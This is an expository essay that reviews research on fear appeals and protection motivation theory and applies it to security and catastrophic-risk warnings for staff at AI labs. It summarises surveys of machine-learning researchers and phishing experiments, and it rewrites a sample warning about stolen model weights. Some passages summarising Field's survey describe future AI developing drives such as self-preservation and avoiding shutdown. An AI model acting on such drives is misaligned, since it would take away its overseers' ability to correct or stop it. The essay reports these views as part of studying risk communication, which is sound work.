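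Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, studied why companies so rarely defend against attacks on machine-learning models. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Most worked on business tasks such as forecasting sales or valuing property. Nearly half had not known about such attacks, and only one had implemented a defence. Several thought machine learning and security were unrelated, and one called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Their employers' security training covered passwords and phishing but not attacks on models. It was often unclear who was responsible for defending a model, and the security and machine-learning teams had little contact.

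After the interviewers explained the attacks, some participants wanted to learn more. Others still thought the subject was outside their expertise and did not want to pursue it. Protection motivation theory has no component for whether people see a task as their job. In a survey, seeing it as someone else's job could show up as low self-efficacy ("I don't know enough about security") or low perceived vulnerability ("attackers go after the network, not my model"). But a researcher could score high on both and still leave the matter to the security team.

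Three participants in the same interviews had taken university courses that covered attacks on machine learning. Each could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a specific defence. If this is typical, people who have heard a lot about a danger may still be unsure how to defend against it.

Mink and colleagues warn that freelancers on Upwork may not represent practitioners in general. These freelancers are probably even less like the staff of leading labs, many of whom will know these attacks well. Labs could easily have the same division between the people who build models and the people who protect them, since it comes from how companies assign work as much as from what individuals know.

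*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes two other studies that found similar weaknesses among machine-learning practitioners. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners had little awareness of the threats because they put making the product work ahead of security. In the survey *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become targets. That fits the theory's claim about vulnerability, though an attack may also prompt managers to order defences whatever their engineers believe.

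Some AI developers already know about the risks. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on top of models that others have trained. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed 86 more and compared the developers' concerns with 874 reported AI incidents. The developers were well aware of problems such as leaked data, biased outputs and misuse, but often did too little about them, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. They lacked concrete guidelines, and some were much more thorough than others. More information about the threat would probably not have helped them much.

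Recruitment may partly explain the contrast with Mink and colleagues. Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and interviewed 13 of them. The other five interviewees came from the team's own contacts. People who agree to talk about the safety of AI software for an hour may be unusually aware of the issue. The study also excluded the replacement of humans by superintelligent machines, so its findings apply more to the credentials message than to the catastrophe message.

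*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes developers who use AI coding assistants without formal guidance on security. Some took precautions on their own by restricting what the assistant could do, checking its changes one at a time, or asking it about remaining security problems once the code worked. Most of the less experienced developers did none of this. A warning that omits efficacy information may therefore do little harm to a lab's senior engineers, who can work out their own response, but may leave new staff with a threat they don't know how to address.

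Beliefs also differ between roles. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of them on AI development teams. Product managers, requirements analysts and researchers knew more about most principles of AI ethics than software testers and security staff did. Security and privacy specialists knew data protection well and concentrated on familiar measures such as encryption and access control. A lab that surveyed only its security team before writing the catastrophe message would learn little about how researchers might respond to it.

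### What AI researchers have said about catastrophic risk

In February and March 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Nearly all had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences, and about two thirds worked only at universities. At some point in the interview, more than half agreed that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this would be dangerous. Those who disagreed often expected developers to solve the problem during their normal work or catch it in testing.

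Many interviewees thought that governments, leading companies or society were already dealing with the risk, or eventually would. Mink and colleagues found the same attitude toward security, a much smaller danger. That attitude would be harder to maintain inside a leading lab, because its staff are among the people the interviewees were relying on. But a researcher there could still assume that the safety team, the executives or a regulator will step in.

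Five or six months later, 82 of the researchers answered a follow-up email. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The study had no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. During the interviews, 13 people had said they might be interested in research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. None of them later reported a new action, but a quarter of those who had said they would not work on alignment did report one. The numbers are small and Gates did not ask everyone about their interest, but a lab that counts expressions of interest could misjudge who will act.

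*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a newer survey that gives a more detailed picture of what researchers believe about the threat. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and collected 111 responses. Field drew the survey's statements from common objections in 42 of Gates's interviews, and participants rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

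| Statement | All who agreed | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
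| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The first two rows add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These people think researchers ought to be concerned about catastrophe and that others exaggerate the risk. A lab that asked only one of the two questions would take them for either a receptive audience or sceptics, depending on which it asked.

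Field found two broad outlooks in the answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that a misbehaving system could simply be turned off. People who saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and gave more weight to safety research. The tool group also knew less about AI safety concepts. Only 21% of all participants were at least fairly familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding shutdown.

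Field suggests from this that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried, rather than become worried by reading about it. And the sample included a few safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme, who knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else. In a sample this small, even a few such people can produce a modest correlation. If a lab gave its sceptical staff a glossary, they might learn the terms without changing their opinions.

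The survey is a poor guide to labs for other reasons too. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in the subject may have been more willing to reply. Only 16.3% of participants worked in industry, which is 14 to 18 people, depending on how many answered that question. AI has also advanced a lot since the survey, and Field warns that results only a few years old may no longer hold.

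Most importantly for the theory, Field asked about the threat and hardly at all about coping. Respondents did not have to say whether reporting a result early or delaying a launch would reduce the risk, or whether they could do either. Even a representative sample would therefore provide only half of the information needed to apply the theory.

### Field's reading test

Field's survey also included a small experiment in which participants rated the statements, read one of four texts chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One text was an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims. Another was an essay by Bill Joy that warned mainly about other technologies. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The fourth, used for comparison, was a WIRED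 article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or human extinction.

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The vivid scenario did not have a detectably larger effect than the WIRED article. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four, but it did not change their views detectably more than the others did.

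Field takes this as a sign that people hold stable worldviews and may become defensive when someone challenges them. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading into the final third of the survey. If they were evenly divided, about 22 people read each text. A comparison between two groups of 22 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, and usually misses smaller ones. Asking the same people before and after helps. If their two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.8, the detectable difference falls to

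0.85 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.54

That is still nearly twice the average effect of 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. The vivid scenario could have worked as well as a typical fear appeal, or backfired by the same amount, and Field would not have been able to tell.

The 24 people who dropped out add to the uncertainty. Some may have been short of time, while others may have left to avoid an unpleasant subject, which would be a defensive response. The test also measured beliefs about AI rather than willingness to act, so it provides little evidence about protection motivation.

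Written comments can also be hard to interpret. One participant dismissed the reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected that it extrapolated naively from a graph. A survey could easily record both comments as defensive dismissal. But a researcher who rejects a forecast because the evidence looks thin isn't necessarily trying to control fear, and may be right. To tell the difference, a lab would have to ask people how frightened they felt and what evidence would change their minds.

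### Scoring an audience before writing to it

Many AI researchers may be close to the householders who ignored radon, since 43% of Field's participants thought the risks of catastrophic AI were overstated. The public may see these risks differently. Witte placed nuclear accidents and DNA technology among the hazards that the public seems to dread and feel unable to control, and AI catastrophe looks similar. A message that concentrates on efficacy might therefore suit the public better than it suits these researchers.

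Witte's Risk Behavior Diagnosis scale is a way to measure where an audience stands. People rate 12 statements, three each on severity, vulnerability, response efficacy and self-efficacy. The first six ratings add up to a threat score and the other six to an efficacy score. The diagnosis comes from subtraction:

score = efficacy − threat

A negative score means that threat outweighs efficacy and that the person is controlling their fear. The sender should talk only about efficacy, because the person is already too frightened. A positive score means that the person is controlling the danger, and the sender can stress the threat as well, provided the message also covers the remedy.

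Suppose two teams at a lab rate the statements from 1 to 5, so that the threat and efficacy totals can each range from 6 to 30. Team A scores 26 for threat and 22 for efficacy, and subtracting threat from efficacy gives −4. Team B scores 12 and 20, which gives +8. By this scale, Team A is controlling its fear and Team B is ready to deal with the danger. But Team B is less confident than Team A, and its score is positive only because it isn't worried.

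| Team | Threat | Efficacy | Score | Likely state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 22 | −4 | Worried, and fairly confident in the remedy |
| B | 12 | 20 | +8 | Unworried, so unlikely to act |
| C | 20 | 28 | +8 | Concerned, confident and ready to act |

Teams B and C have the same score but need different messages. Team B may need a reason to take the threat seriously, while Team C may need only a date and a link. A team with the lowest possible threat score and the highest possible efficacy score would get 30 − 6 = +24, the best result on the scale, yet have almost no reason to act. Witte's model predicts that such people won't respond, so the problem is reducing two scores to one.

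The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) describes an alternative favoured by several commentators, multiplying the beliefs as Rogers did in 1975. Multiplying the totals gives 572 for Team A, 240 for Team B and 560 for Team C. This correctly puts the unworried team last, but it gives Teams A and C similar scores when Witte's model predicts that one will become defensive and the other will act. A lab should therefore report threat and efficacy separately.

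Averages can also mislead. Suppose half of Team A has a threat score of 30 and an efficacy score of 16, and the other half has 22 and 28. The team still averages 26 for threat and 22 for efficacy, but efficacy minus threat is −14 for one half and +6 for the other, so a message written for the average would suit neither half.

The efficacy total can hide a similar split within one person. Someone who scores 20 might moderately believe both that the remedy works and that they can carry it out, or might be nearly certain of one and have almost no faith in the other. In a French version of the scale for diabetes screening, answers about the two kinds of efficacy were so closely correlated that they formed a single factor. This is plausible for a medical test that nearly anyone can take, but the answers probably wouldn't match as closely when the remedy depends on decisions that a lab's executives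 make.

Finally, zero has no special meaning on this scale. If the survey calls a threat "catastrophic" instead of "serious", fewer people may agree, and Team A's score could move from negative to positive without anyone changing their mind. So the scores are more useful for comparing teams that answered the same questions than for deciding whether a team has passed Witte's critical point.

### Questions for a lab to ask

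Mink and colleagues did not mention security when recruiting participants, and began by asking about participants' work, to see whether anyone raised the subject unprompted. A lab can do the same by asking, "What could go wrong with the system you are working on, and who would deal with it?" People who name the threat themselves have a different starting point from those who only agree that it exists after reading about it in a survey.

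The remaining questions need a specific action. A researcher may feel perfectly able to set up a hardware key, less able to drop an experiment and quite unable to postpone a launch, so one general question about confidence would produce an average of three unrelated answers. For the request to report worrying results early, the lab could ask:

1. If a dangerous fault in one of our models reached users, how bad could the harm be?
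2. If people on your team did not report worrying results early, how likely is it that such a fault would reach users?
3. How much would an early report from you reduce that risk?
4. How confident are you that you could recognise a worrying result and explain it clearly?
5. Could you report it without anyone else's permission?
6. What would reporting it cost you in time, effort or standing with colleagues?
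7. What would you gain by waiting until after the launch?
8. Whose job is it to report such a result?
9. What did you do the last time you saw one?
10. How likely are you to report the next one within a day?

Questions 1 to 4 and 10 work well as ratings from 1 to 7, and the others work better as open questions or with a short list of answers. Question 2 is conditional, as Balla and Hagger recommend. To ask about the hardware key, the lab would replace the fault with the theft of model weights and ask about setting up the key by Friday. An engineer who rates the threat and the key highly but answers "the security team" to question 8 needs to hear that the job is theirs. A researcher who answers "no" to question 5 needs a change in the lab's procedures before any warning can help.

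## Wording the threat: likelihood, severity and personal relevance

Once a lab knows what its staff believe, whoever writes the warning must decide how bad and how likely the harm should sound, how specific to be, and whose harm to describe. Most health warnings concern the reader's own body, but at work the harm often falls on somebody else. If a thief uses an engineer's account to copy model weights, the lab loses a valuable asset and the public may be in danger, but the engineer may lose nothing.

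### Severity or likelihood

The experimental evidence favours stressing likelihood over severity, even though a disaster is easier to describe than a probability. In the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, only the messages about vulnerability clearly changed behaviour. *Speak their Language* (Johnston, Warkentin and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2014 review of health research by Ruiter and colleagues, which similarly found that vulnerability and the two kinds of efficacy made messages persuasive. Severity did so only alongside instructions for acting and wording that encouraged readers to affirm their own worth.

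One possible reason is that beliefs about severity have little room to rise. An engineer might rate the severity of weight theft at 9 out of 10 and their own vulnerability at 1. *Cyber Security Fear Appeals* (Renaud and Dupuis, 2019) cites an argument that people multiply the two, which gives a perceived threat of 9 × 1 = 9. One more point of severity raises it to 10, while one more point of vulnerability raises it to 18. If people instead add the two with equal weights, a point of either raises the perceived threat by the same amount, but the engineer's severity rating can rise by only one point, while their vulnerability rating can rise by nine. Some engineers still need the argument about severity, such as those who think rivals will publish equally good models within months.

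Stressing severity may also affect confidence in the remedy. Johnston and Warkentin (2010) found that a greater threat went with less faith in the remedy. Orazi and Pizzetti (2015) repeated the study with online banking in *Revisiting fear appeals*, but their participants had more faith in the recommended action when they saw the threat as severe.

Boss, Galletta and colleagues (2015), in *What Do Systems Users Have to Fear?*, varied the strength of the whole fear appeal. One study tracked over time whether people backed up their data, and a shorter one looked at their use of anti-malware software. Their model, which included fear and actual behaviour, fitted the results better than earlier models had. Later researchers have taken the work to favour explicit warnings sent repeatedly over vaguer ones sent once. That comparison changes both the wording and the number of messages, so it doesn't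 show whether a lab should write a stronger warning or resend the one it has. A well-fitting model also doesn't show that a strong warning is better than none. Jansen and van Schaik (2017), in *Persuading end users to act cautiously online*, compared strong, weak and absent fear messages about phishing, and concluded that fear combined with advice can increase people's intention to act securely.

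### One extra paragraph at a Canadian university

Shuraida (2025), in *You've been Phished!*, tested the wording of likelihood on employees of a medium-sized Canadian university. The university's security consultant first sent all 750 staff a fake phishing email that posed as a shared file with an updated policy. About seven weeks later, the university's directors emailed a warning to 286 administrative and teaching staff, whom Shuraida had randomly assigned to one of two versions.

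In both versions, the directors called phishing widespread and dangerous, listed harms such as identity theft and lost data, and said that people who learn to spot fake emails are less likely to fall for them. They invited staff to take two training sessions of less than five minutes each. The longer version opened with an extra paragraph, in which the directors mentioned the recent phishing simulation and said that the university had been the "victim of a real phishing campaign originating from within our infrastructures". Seven weeks after the warning, the consultant sent a second fake email, which asked staff to verify their accounts.

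| | Longer version | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who received it | 141 | 145 |
| Completed the training | 46 (32.6%) | 32 (22%) |
| Trained staff who clicked in the second fake email | 0 of 46 | 4 of 32 |
| All staff who clicked in the second fake email | No detectable difference (p = .67) | No detectable difference (p = .67) |

The extra paragraph raised the training rate by about 10.6 percentage points (p = .045). The margin of error for groups of this size is about 10 points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 points. Still, these people gave up working time to train, which is better evidence than a stated intention.

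The reason the paragraph worked is less clear. Shuraida treats it as raising each person's sense of vulnerability, but the directors wrote about attacks on the university rather than on the reader. They also revealed that someone was testing staff, and some people may have trained to avoid failing the next test. News of the real attack can't have surprised employees much, since the consultant had already warned all of them about it.

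Shuraida also argues that people who received the longer version learned more from the training, because none of the 46 who completed it clicked on the second fake email, compared with four of the 32 in the other group (p = .014). This is weak evidence because staff were randomly assigned a version but then chose whether to train. The longer version may have attracted careful people who would have ignored the second email anyway.

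Invented totals show how this could happen. Suppose the training taught nobody anything, and 14 people in each group clicked. With the longer version, all 14 would be among the 95 people who skipped the training, so 15% of those who skipped it would have clicked. With the shorter version, four would have taken the training and ten would be among the 113 who skipped it, so the rate among those who skipped it would be 9%. The extra paragraph would have changed who took the training without preventing any clicks.

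The result for the full groups is compatible with this account, but it doesn't rule out some learning. If about one person in ten clicked, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about seven percentage points. Four fewer clicks among 141 people is a difference of less than three points, which the experiment would probably not have detected. The result among trained staff depends on very few clicks. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = .025 for 0 of 46 against 4 of 32, but it would give p = .15 if one of the 46 had clicked.

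All 286 people received a fear appeal, so the experiment can't show whether either version was better than sending nothing, or whether either backfired. The consultant had picked the 286 at random, so the university's 464 other employees could have served as a no-message comparison group, but Shuraida doesn't report their later clicks.

### Concrete and abstract warnings

An abstract warning might mention "growing cyber threats to our organisation", while a concrete one might describe the email an attacker sends, what happens after the click and which files the attacker can then open. *The Effectiveness of Abstract Versus Concrete Fear Appeals in Information Security* (Schuetz, Lowry and colleagues, 2020) compared the two styles in three experiments. The experiments drew on construal-level theory, which holds that people think about nearby events in detail and distant ones in general terms.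 Concrete appeals aroused more fear and motivated protection more strongly, and they increased actual compliance as well as intentions. According to Shuraida, however, the experiments measured whether people intended to learn the signs of targeted phishing emails, not whether they later resisted such emails.

Two of the three experiments by Schuetz and colleagues differed only in whether the participants were people at work or people who looked after their own computers. The researchers expected the appeals to have less effect on people at work, but that group reported more fear and more motivation to protect themselves. This needn't contradict Mou and colleagues, who found weaker relationships between beliefs and intentions in workplaces. Employees can be highly motivated on average even if their beliefs about the threat don't explain which of them are the most motivated.

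General warnings can also be easy to dismiss. Bada, Sasse and Nurse (2019) argue in *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns* that people treat an impersonal presentation as one more obligatory session and may find a stock photo of a hacker funny. Shuraida's extra paragraph may have worked partly because it described an incident at the reader's own workplace instead of a general danger.

A lab could make the catastrophe message concrete by describing something one of its own models did in testing last month, how often this happened, and what the researchers still don't understand. Readers can check an account like that, and may know the people who ran the test. A detailed story about the future is not concrete in this sense. In Field's reading test, a vivid scenario about advanced AI had no detectably larger effect on researchers than an unrelated article.

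### When the harm falls on the employer

Many employees do not see security threats as personally relevant, according to *Speak their Language*, which draws partly on brain-imaging research by Warkentin, Walden and colleagues (2016). One remedy is to add a personal threat, such as punishment for ignoring the advice. *An Enhanced Fear Appeal Rhetorical Framework* (Johnston, Warkentin and Siponen, 2015) studied this approach using hypothetical scenarios with employees of a Finnish city government.

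The messages covered stolen passwords, unencrypted USB sticks and unlocked workstations. Each described a threat to the city's data and an easy precaution, then warned that people who skipped the precaution were breaking policy, "letting down your peers and administrators", and might face punishment. Employees rated their beliefs and intentions from 1 to 5. Formal sanctions meant official punishment, while informal ones meant losing the respect of colleagues or a manager, or damaging one's career.

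| Belief | Correlation with intention to comply |
|---|---|
| The precaution works (response efficacy) | 0.43 |
| I can easily take it (self-efficacy) | 0.38 |
| The harm would be severe | 0.33 |
| Informal sanctions are likely | 0.31 |
| Formal sanctions are likely | 0.22 |
| Informal sanctions would cause me problems | 0.22 |
| Punishment would be swift | 0.16 |
| Formal sanctions would cause me problems | −0.07 |
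| The threat is likely to reach me (vulnerability) | −0.11 |

Johnston and colleagues concluded that informal sanctions strengthen a fear appeal. The correlations give some support to their emphasis on informal sanctions. People who expected informal sanctions tended to expect formal ones too, with a correlation of 0.66 between the two beliefs. A regression that includes only these two beliefs separates their contributions:

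informal: (0.31 − 0.66 × 0.22) / (1 − 0.66²) ≈ 0.29

formal: (0.22 − 0.66 × 0.31) / (1 − 0.66²) ≈ 0.03

Once the regression accounts for expected disapproval and career damage, the expectation of official punishment predicts almost nothing. But these figures compare people who all received the paragraph about sanctions, so they can't show what would happen if a lab added or removed such a paragraph. Someone who cares a lot about colleagues' opinions may follow every policy regardless of what the security team writes.

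The table also seems to contradict the case for stressing likelihood, since people who felt more vulnerable were slightly less inclined to comply. But as with hardware keys, being inclined to comply may make people feel less vulnerable. Belief that the threat was severe correlated positively with response efficacy (0.41) and self-efficacy (0.45), in line with what Orazi and Pizzetti found.

A dissertation by Brown (2017), *Examining the Behavioral Intention of Individuals' Compliance with Information Security Policies*, covers people somewhat closer to lab engineers. Brown recruited information technology professionals through SurveyMonkey and gave some of them a fear appeal. Only self-efficacy, and none of the beliefs about threats or sanctions, was a statistically significant predictor of the intention to comply. Brown suggests that the appeal may have failed to motivate people, or that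 these professionals already knew too much about security policies for it to matter. Either explanation could easily apply at a lab.

Threatening staff with punishment creates a second danger, which they can avoid by hiding their mistakes. An engineer who has typed a password into a fake page can escape a reprimand by keeping quiet, which gives the thief more time. If a lab mentions punishment at all, it would do better to threaten it for hiding a mistake than for making one.

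Describing the same harm in different words may be a gentler way to make it personal. In a field experiment at a large US organisation, Johnston, Warkentin and colleagues changed fewer than a dozen words in a security message, for example from "your" to "our", without changing its advice. Employees were more likely to act on the version that matched how strongly they identified with the organisation, and the effect was large. "Our models" may therefore not move everyone at a lab. Some researchers feel more loyalty to their team, their field or the public than to the company, and a message to them could describe how someone could use a stolen model to harm other people.

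### Using incidents as examples

Real events make a warning concrete, but only if the writer reports them accurately. Suppose a security start-up announces that its AI agents entered a rival lab's business systems within a day, through a supplier's software, and reached salary records. The lab confirms a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact details but no model weights, and accuses the start-up of overstating the risk.

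Suppose also that police arrest an engineer at another lab on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a meeting room. The engineer denies it, and the lab finds no sign that anyone has accessed its model weights.

A security team could use the intrusion to show that a supplier's software can let outsiders in, and the arrest to show that labs have to consider threats from insiders. Neither case is evidence that a foreign state has stolen model weights, and an engineer can't use either to estimate how likely an attack on their own account is. If the team wrote that "AI agents broke into a rival lab within a day", many readers would know that the rival disputes how serious this was, and might doubt the rest of the message. Mentioning the salary records would make the threat feel personal to staff, but the writer would have to attribute that detail to the start-up.

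The example should also match the action. A hardware login key doesn't protect against a hidden recorder, and it may not stop an intruder who comes in through a supplier's software. An engineer who notices the mismatch may reasonably conclude that the key doesn't work. The arrest better suits a request to report unfamiliar devices, and the intrusion better suits a request to remove unused third-party apps.

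### Rewriting a warning about stolen weights

Suppose a lab's security team has drafted this message:

> Nation-state actors pose a severe and growing threat to our model weights. A compromise could have catastrophic consequences for the company and for global security. All staff must remain vigilant and follow security best practice.

An engineer can agree with the whole message and still not know whether it concerns them. Here is a version for an engineer who holds production credentials, the login details for the systems where the weights are in use. The figures and events are invented, and a real lab would have to take them from its own records.

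> Your account is one of 40 that can read the production weights. Anyone who signs in as you could copy them, and we could not get the copy back. Last month, three people with this access received emails that linked to a fake version of our login page. None of them entered a password. We don't know who sent the emails or whether the sender wanted the weights. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want them, but we have no evidence that one is targeting you. A hardware key will not work on a fake login page, so please set yours up by Friday.

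The new version is more personal because it describes what the engineer's account can do. It doesn't threaten punishment. It conveys severity through a fact, that the lab can't recover a copied file, rather than through adjectives. The recommended action is brief, but the message needs it. The randomised experiment on passwords in *Scaring People is Not Enough* suggests that security warnings should not use fear on its own.

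The hardest part is the likelihood. Suppose each of the 40 accounts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken into during a year, and that the chances are independent. The chance that an intruder gets into at least one account is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039

or about 4%. An engineer who hears only "1 in 1,000" may decide not to bother, while one who hears only "4%" may take it for the risk to their own account. If a lab can defend such an estimate, it should give both figures and explain the difference. Most labs probably can't, so the rewritten message reports what the security team saw and admits what it doesn't know. This also suits the audience, since people who build models for a living are likely to notice a trend that rests on three emails.

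Describing one threat in detail can make people less alert to others. An engineer who has just read about fake login pages may be less suspicious of a phone call from someone who claims to work on the help desk. People who don't receive the message may also decide they are safe. Renaud and Dupuis give the example of a ransomware warning to Windows users that makes Apple users complacent. Staff without access to the weights therefore need their own version, which could explain that an intruder might use their account to write a convincing message to a colleague who has access.

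If nobody has sent the lab's engineers a fake login page, the security team should leave out the sentence about one rather than borrow a more frightening story from another company. It can write, "We have seen no attempts on these accounts this year, but we might not notice a careful one." It would still be true that the engineer's account can read the weights and that the lab couldn't get a stolen copy back.

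## Giving people an action they can carry out

The rewritten warning about stolen weights is enough to get many engineers to set up a hardware key. But some won't know where to collect a key, and others depend on an old internal tool that doesn't accept one. The lab can add a sentence to the warning saying where to collect a key, but it can help the engineers who depend on the old tool only by fixing it.

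### Telling people they can, and making it easy

A lab can raise response efficacy by explaining how the action stops the threat. For example, a hardware key checks the address of the login page before it responds, so a fake page collects nothing a thief could use later. Engineers can verify this explanation, which they can't do with a phrase like "security best practice".

Self-efficacy is harder to raise with words. *DASP* borrows the psychologist Albert Bandura's four sources of confidence: succeeding at the task, watching similar people succeed, hearing encouragement from influential people, and feeling good. A line such as "anyone can do this" provides only encouragement. If the security team brings a box of keys to a meeting and everyone registers one, each person succeeds at the task and sees colleagues succeed too. Because feeling good is also a source of confidence, a fear appeal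 that makes people anxious could make them less sure of themselves.

A message can make an action seem easier, but only until someone tries it. If the lab promises that setup takes five minutes and it takes an hour, engineers will doubt the next estimate too. To make the action easier in practice, the lab has to deliver the keys, repair the old tool or give people time.

General technical confidence doesn't guarantee confidence in a specific practice. An engineer who debugs training runs on thousands of chips may not know how to register a backup key, or whom to call after losing the first one. General security courses may also fail to prepare people for specific tasks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) found no significant relationship between how recently employees of a large American healthcare organisation had taken a mandatory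 annual security course and whether they clicked on links in simulated phishing emails.

### Experiments that separate the threat from the remedy

Most experiments on security messages compare a complete fear appeal with no appeal, so they can't show whether the threat or the advice caused any effect. In *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages*, Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego (2016) tested the two separately and observed what people did. They recruited 5,065 people in Germany, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the UK to buy desktop wallpaper in a mock online store. Participants' pay depended partly on how safely they behaved.

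Four of the ten groups tested protection motivation theory. The control group saw only the words "Navigate safely". The threat group also read that careless behaviour could expose their personal data or put a virus on their computer. The coping group instead read that they could easily reduce the risk by choosing secure connections, logging out and using strong passwords. The fourth group read both texts.

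| Behaviour | Control (507 people) | Threat (504) | Coping (505) | Both (508) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a slower, secure connection | 83% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| Paid €2 to a trusted vendor instead of taking a free download | 52% | 67% | 63% | 68% |
| Average password strength, from 0 to 6 | 3.03 | 3.08 | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| Logged out at the end | 18% | 18% | 36% | 32% |

The coping text doubled the share of people who logged out, while the threat text had no effect. When shoppers chose between vendors, however, the threat text did at least as well as the coping text, probably because the store showed the two vendors together with a security badge next to one, so a worried shopper could see what to do. Nothing on the screen prompted shoppers to log out. A threat may be enough when the remedy is obvious, but otherwise people need instructions.

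Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues (2019) reanalysed these four groups in *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges*. Overall, the coping message improved behaviour significantly more than the threat did, and adding the threat to it brought no further gain. This doesn't prove that confidence was responsible, because the experimenters tested people's knowledge but not their efficacy beliefs, and the coping text may simply have reminded people to log out.

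The threat also drove some people away. In the threat group, 66.2% abandoned the experiment after seeing the message, compared with 62.1% of the control group, a difference that chance would not easily explain. If everyone who left counts as having taken no precaution, the threat raised the number who paid the trusted vendor only from about 20 to 23 per 100 people who saw each message, and the number who logged out fell from about seven to six. But leaving a site that might carry a virus is itself a sensible precaution. Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego suspect that the warning was too realistic and that the most cautious people left.

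In *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory*, Zou, Le and colleagues (2024) looked up American volunteers' email addresses in a database of stolen login details and told 1,386 people about a real breach that had exposed one of their passwords. The researchers advised everyone to change that password. Some people also read about what criminals could do with it, some read instructions for changing it, and some read both. Two weeks later, 1,175 people reported whether they had changed it.

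| | Control | Threat | Coping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to change the password | 58.2% | 67.3% | 62.9% | 62.3% |
| Said two weeks later that they had | 22.7% | 28.0% | 27.3% | 31.1% |
| The same, if everyone who skipped the follow-up left it unchanged | 18.9% | 25.1% | 23.3% | 25.1% |

Compared with the control group, the threat text raised intentions to change, and the two texts together raised reported changes (p = .02 for each). But tests across all four groups found no significant difference in either outcome. Zou and colleagues say people in the threat group were 1.48 times more likely to intend a change, which overstates the effect because 1.48 is an odds ratio. In the threat group, 67.3% intended a change, compared with 58.2% in the control group, a ratio of about 1.16.

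Averaging over the groups gives a rough estimate of what each text added to reported changes:

threat: (28.0 + 31.1)/2 − (22.7 + 27.3)/2 ≈ 4.6 points

coping: (27.3 + 31.1)/2 − (22.7 + 28.0)/2 ≈ 3.9 points

The margin of error on each is about five points, so neither text clearly worked by itself or clearly beat the other. The apparent advantage of combining them also disappears in the third row of the table. These results do limit how badly a threat without instructions could have backfired. The threat group's result was 5.3 points above the control group's, with a margin of about seven, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about two points to a gain of 12. But even this group had received a recommendation, so its result does not test a threat with no remedy.

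The coping text also failed to change the beliefs it targeted. It described the task as easy and said it "only takes a few minutes", but its readers did not differ from other participants in self-efficacy or perceived cost. The threat text raised both perceived vulnerability and belief in the remedy. One explanation is that many people faced obstacles that instructions couldn't remove. Some had forgotten the old password, some requested a reset email that never came, and others couldn't find an account to log in to. A lab's engineers would face a similar obstacle if the security team sent clear instructions for a system that rejected their keys.

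Dupuis, Renaud and Jennings (2022), in *Fear might motivate secure password choices in the short term*, studied the negative emotional effects of such messages. They showed each of 799 online workers one of four videos. The control video had scenery and music. The threat video described how attackers get hold of passwords, and the coping video taught people to make passwords long and unique and keep them secure. The combined video showed the threat and then the advice.

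People who watched the threat video felt more afraid, more hostile, less cheerful and less calm than those who watched the coping video. Those who watched the combined video were also less cheerful and calm than the coping group, but not detectably more afraid. Advice may therefore make a threat less frightening, although the difference in fear between the threat and combined groups was small enough to be chance.

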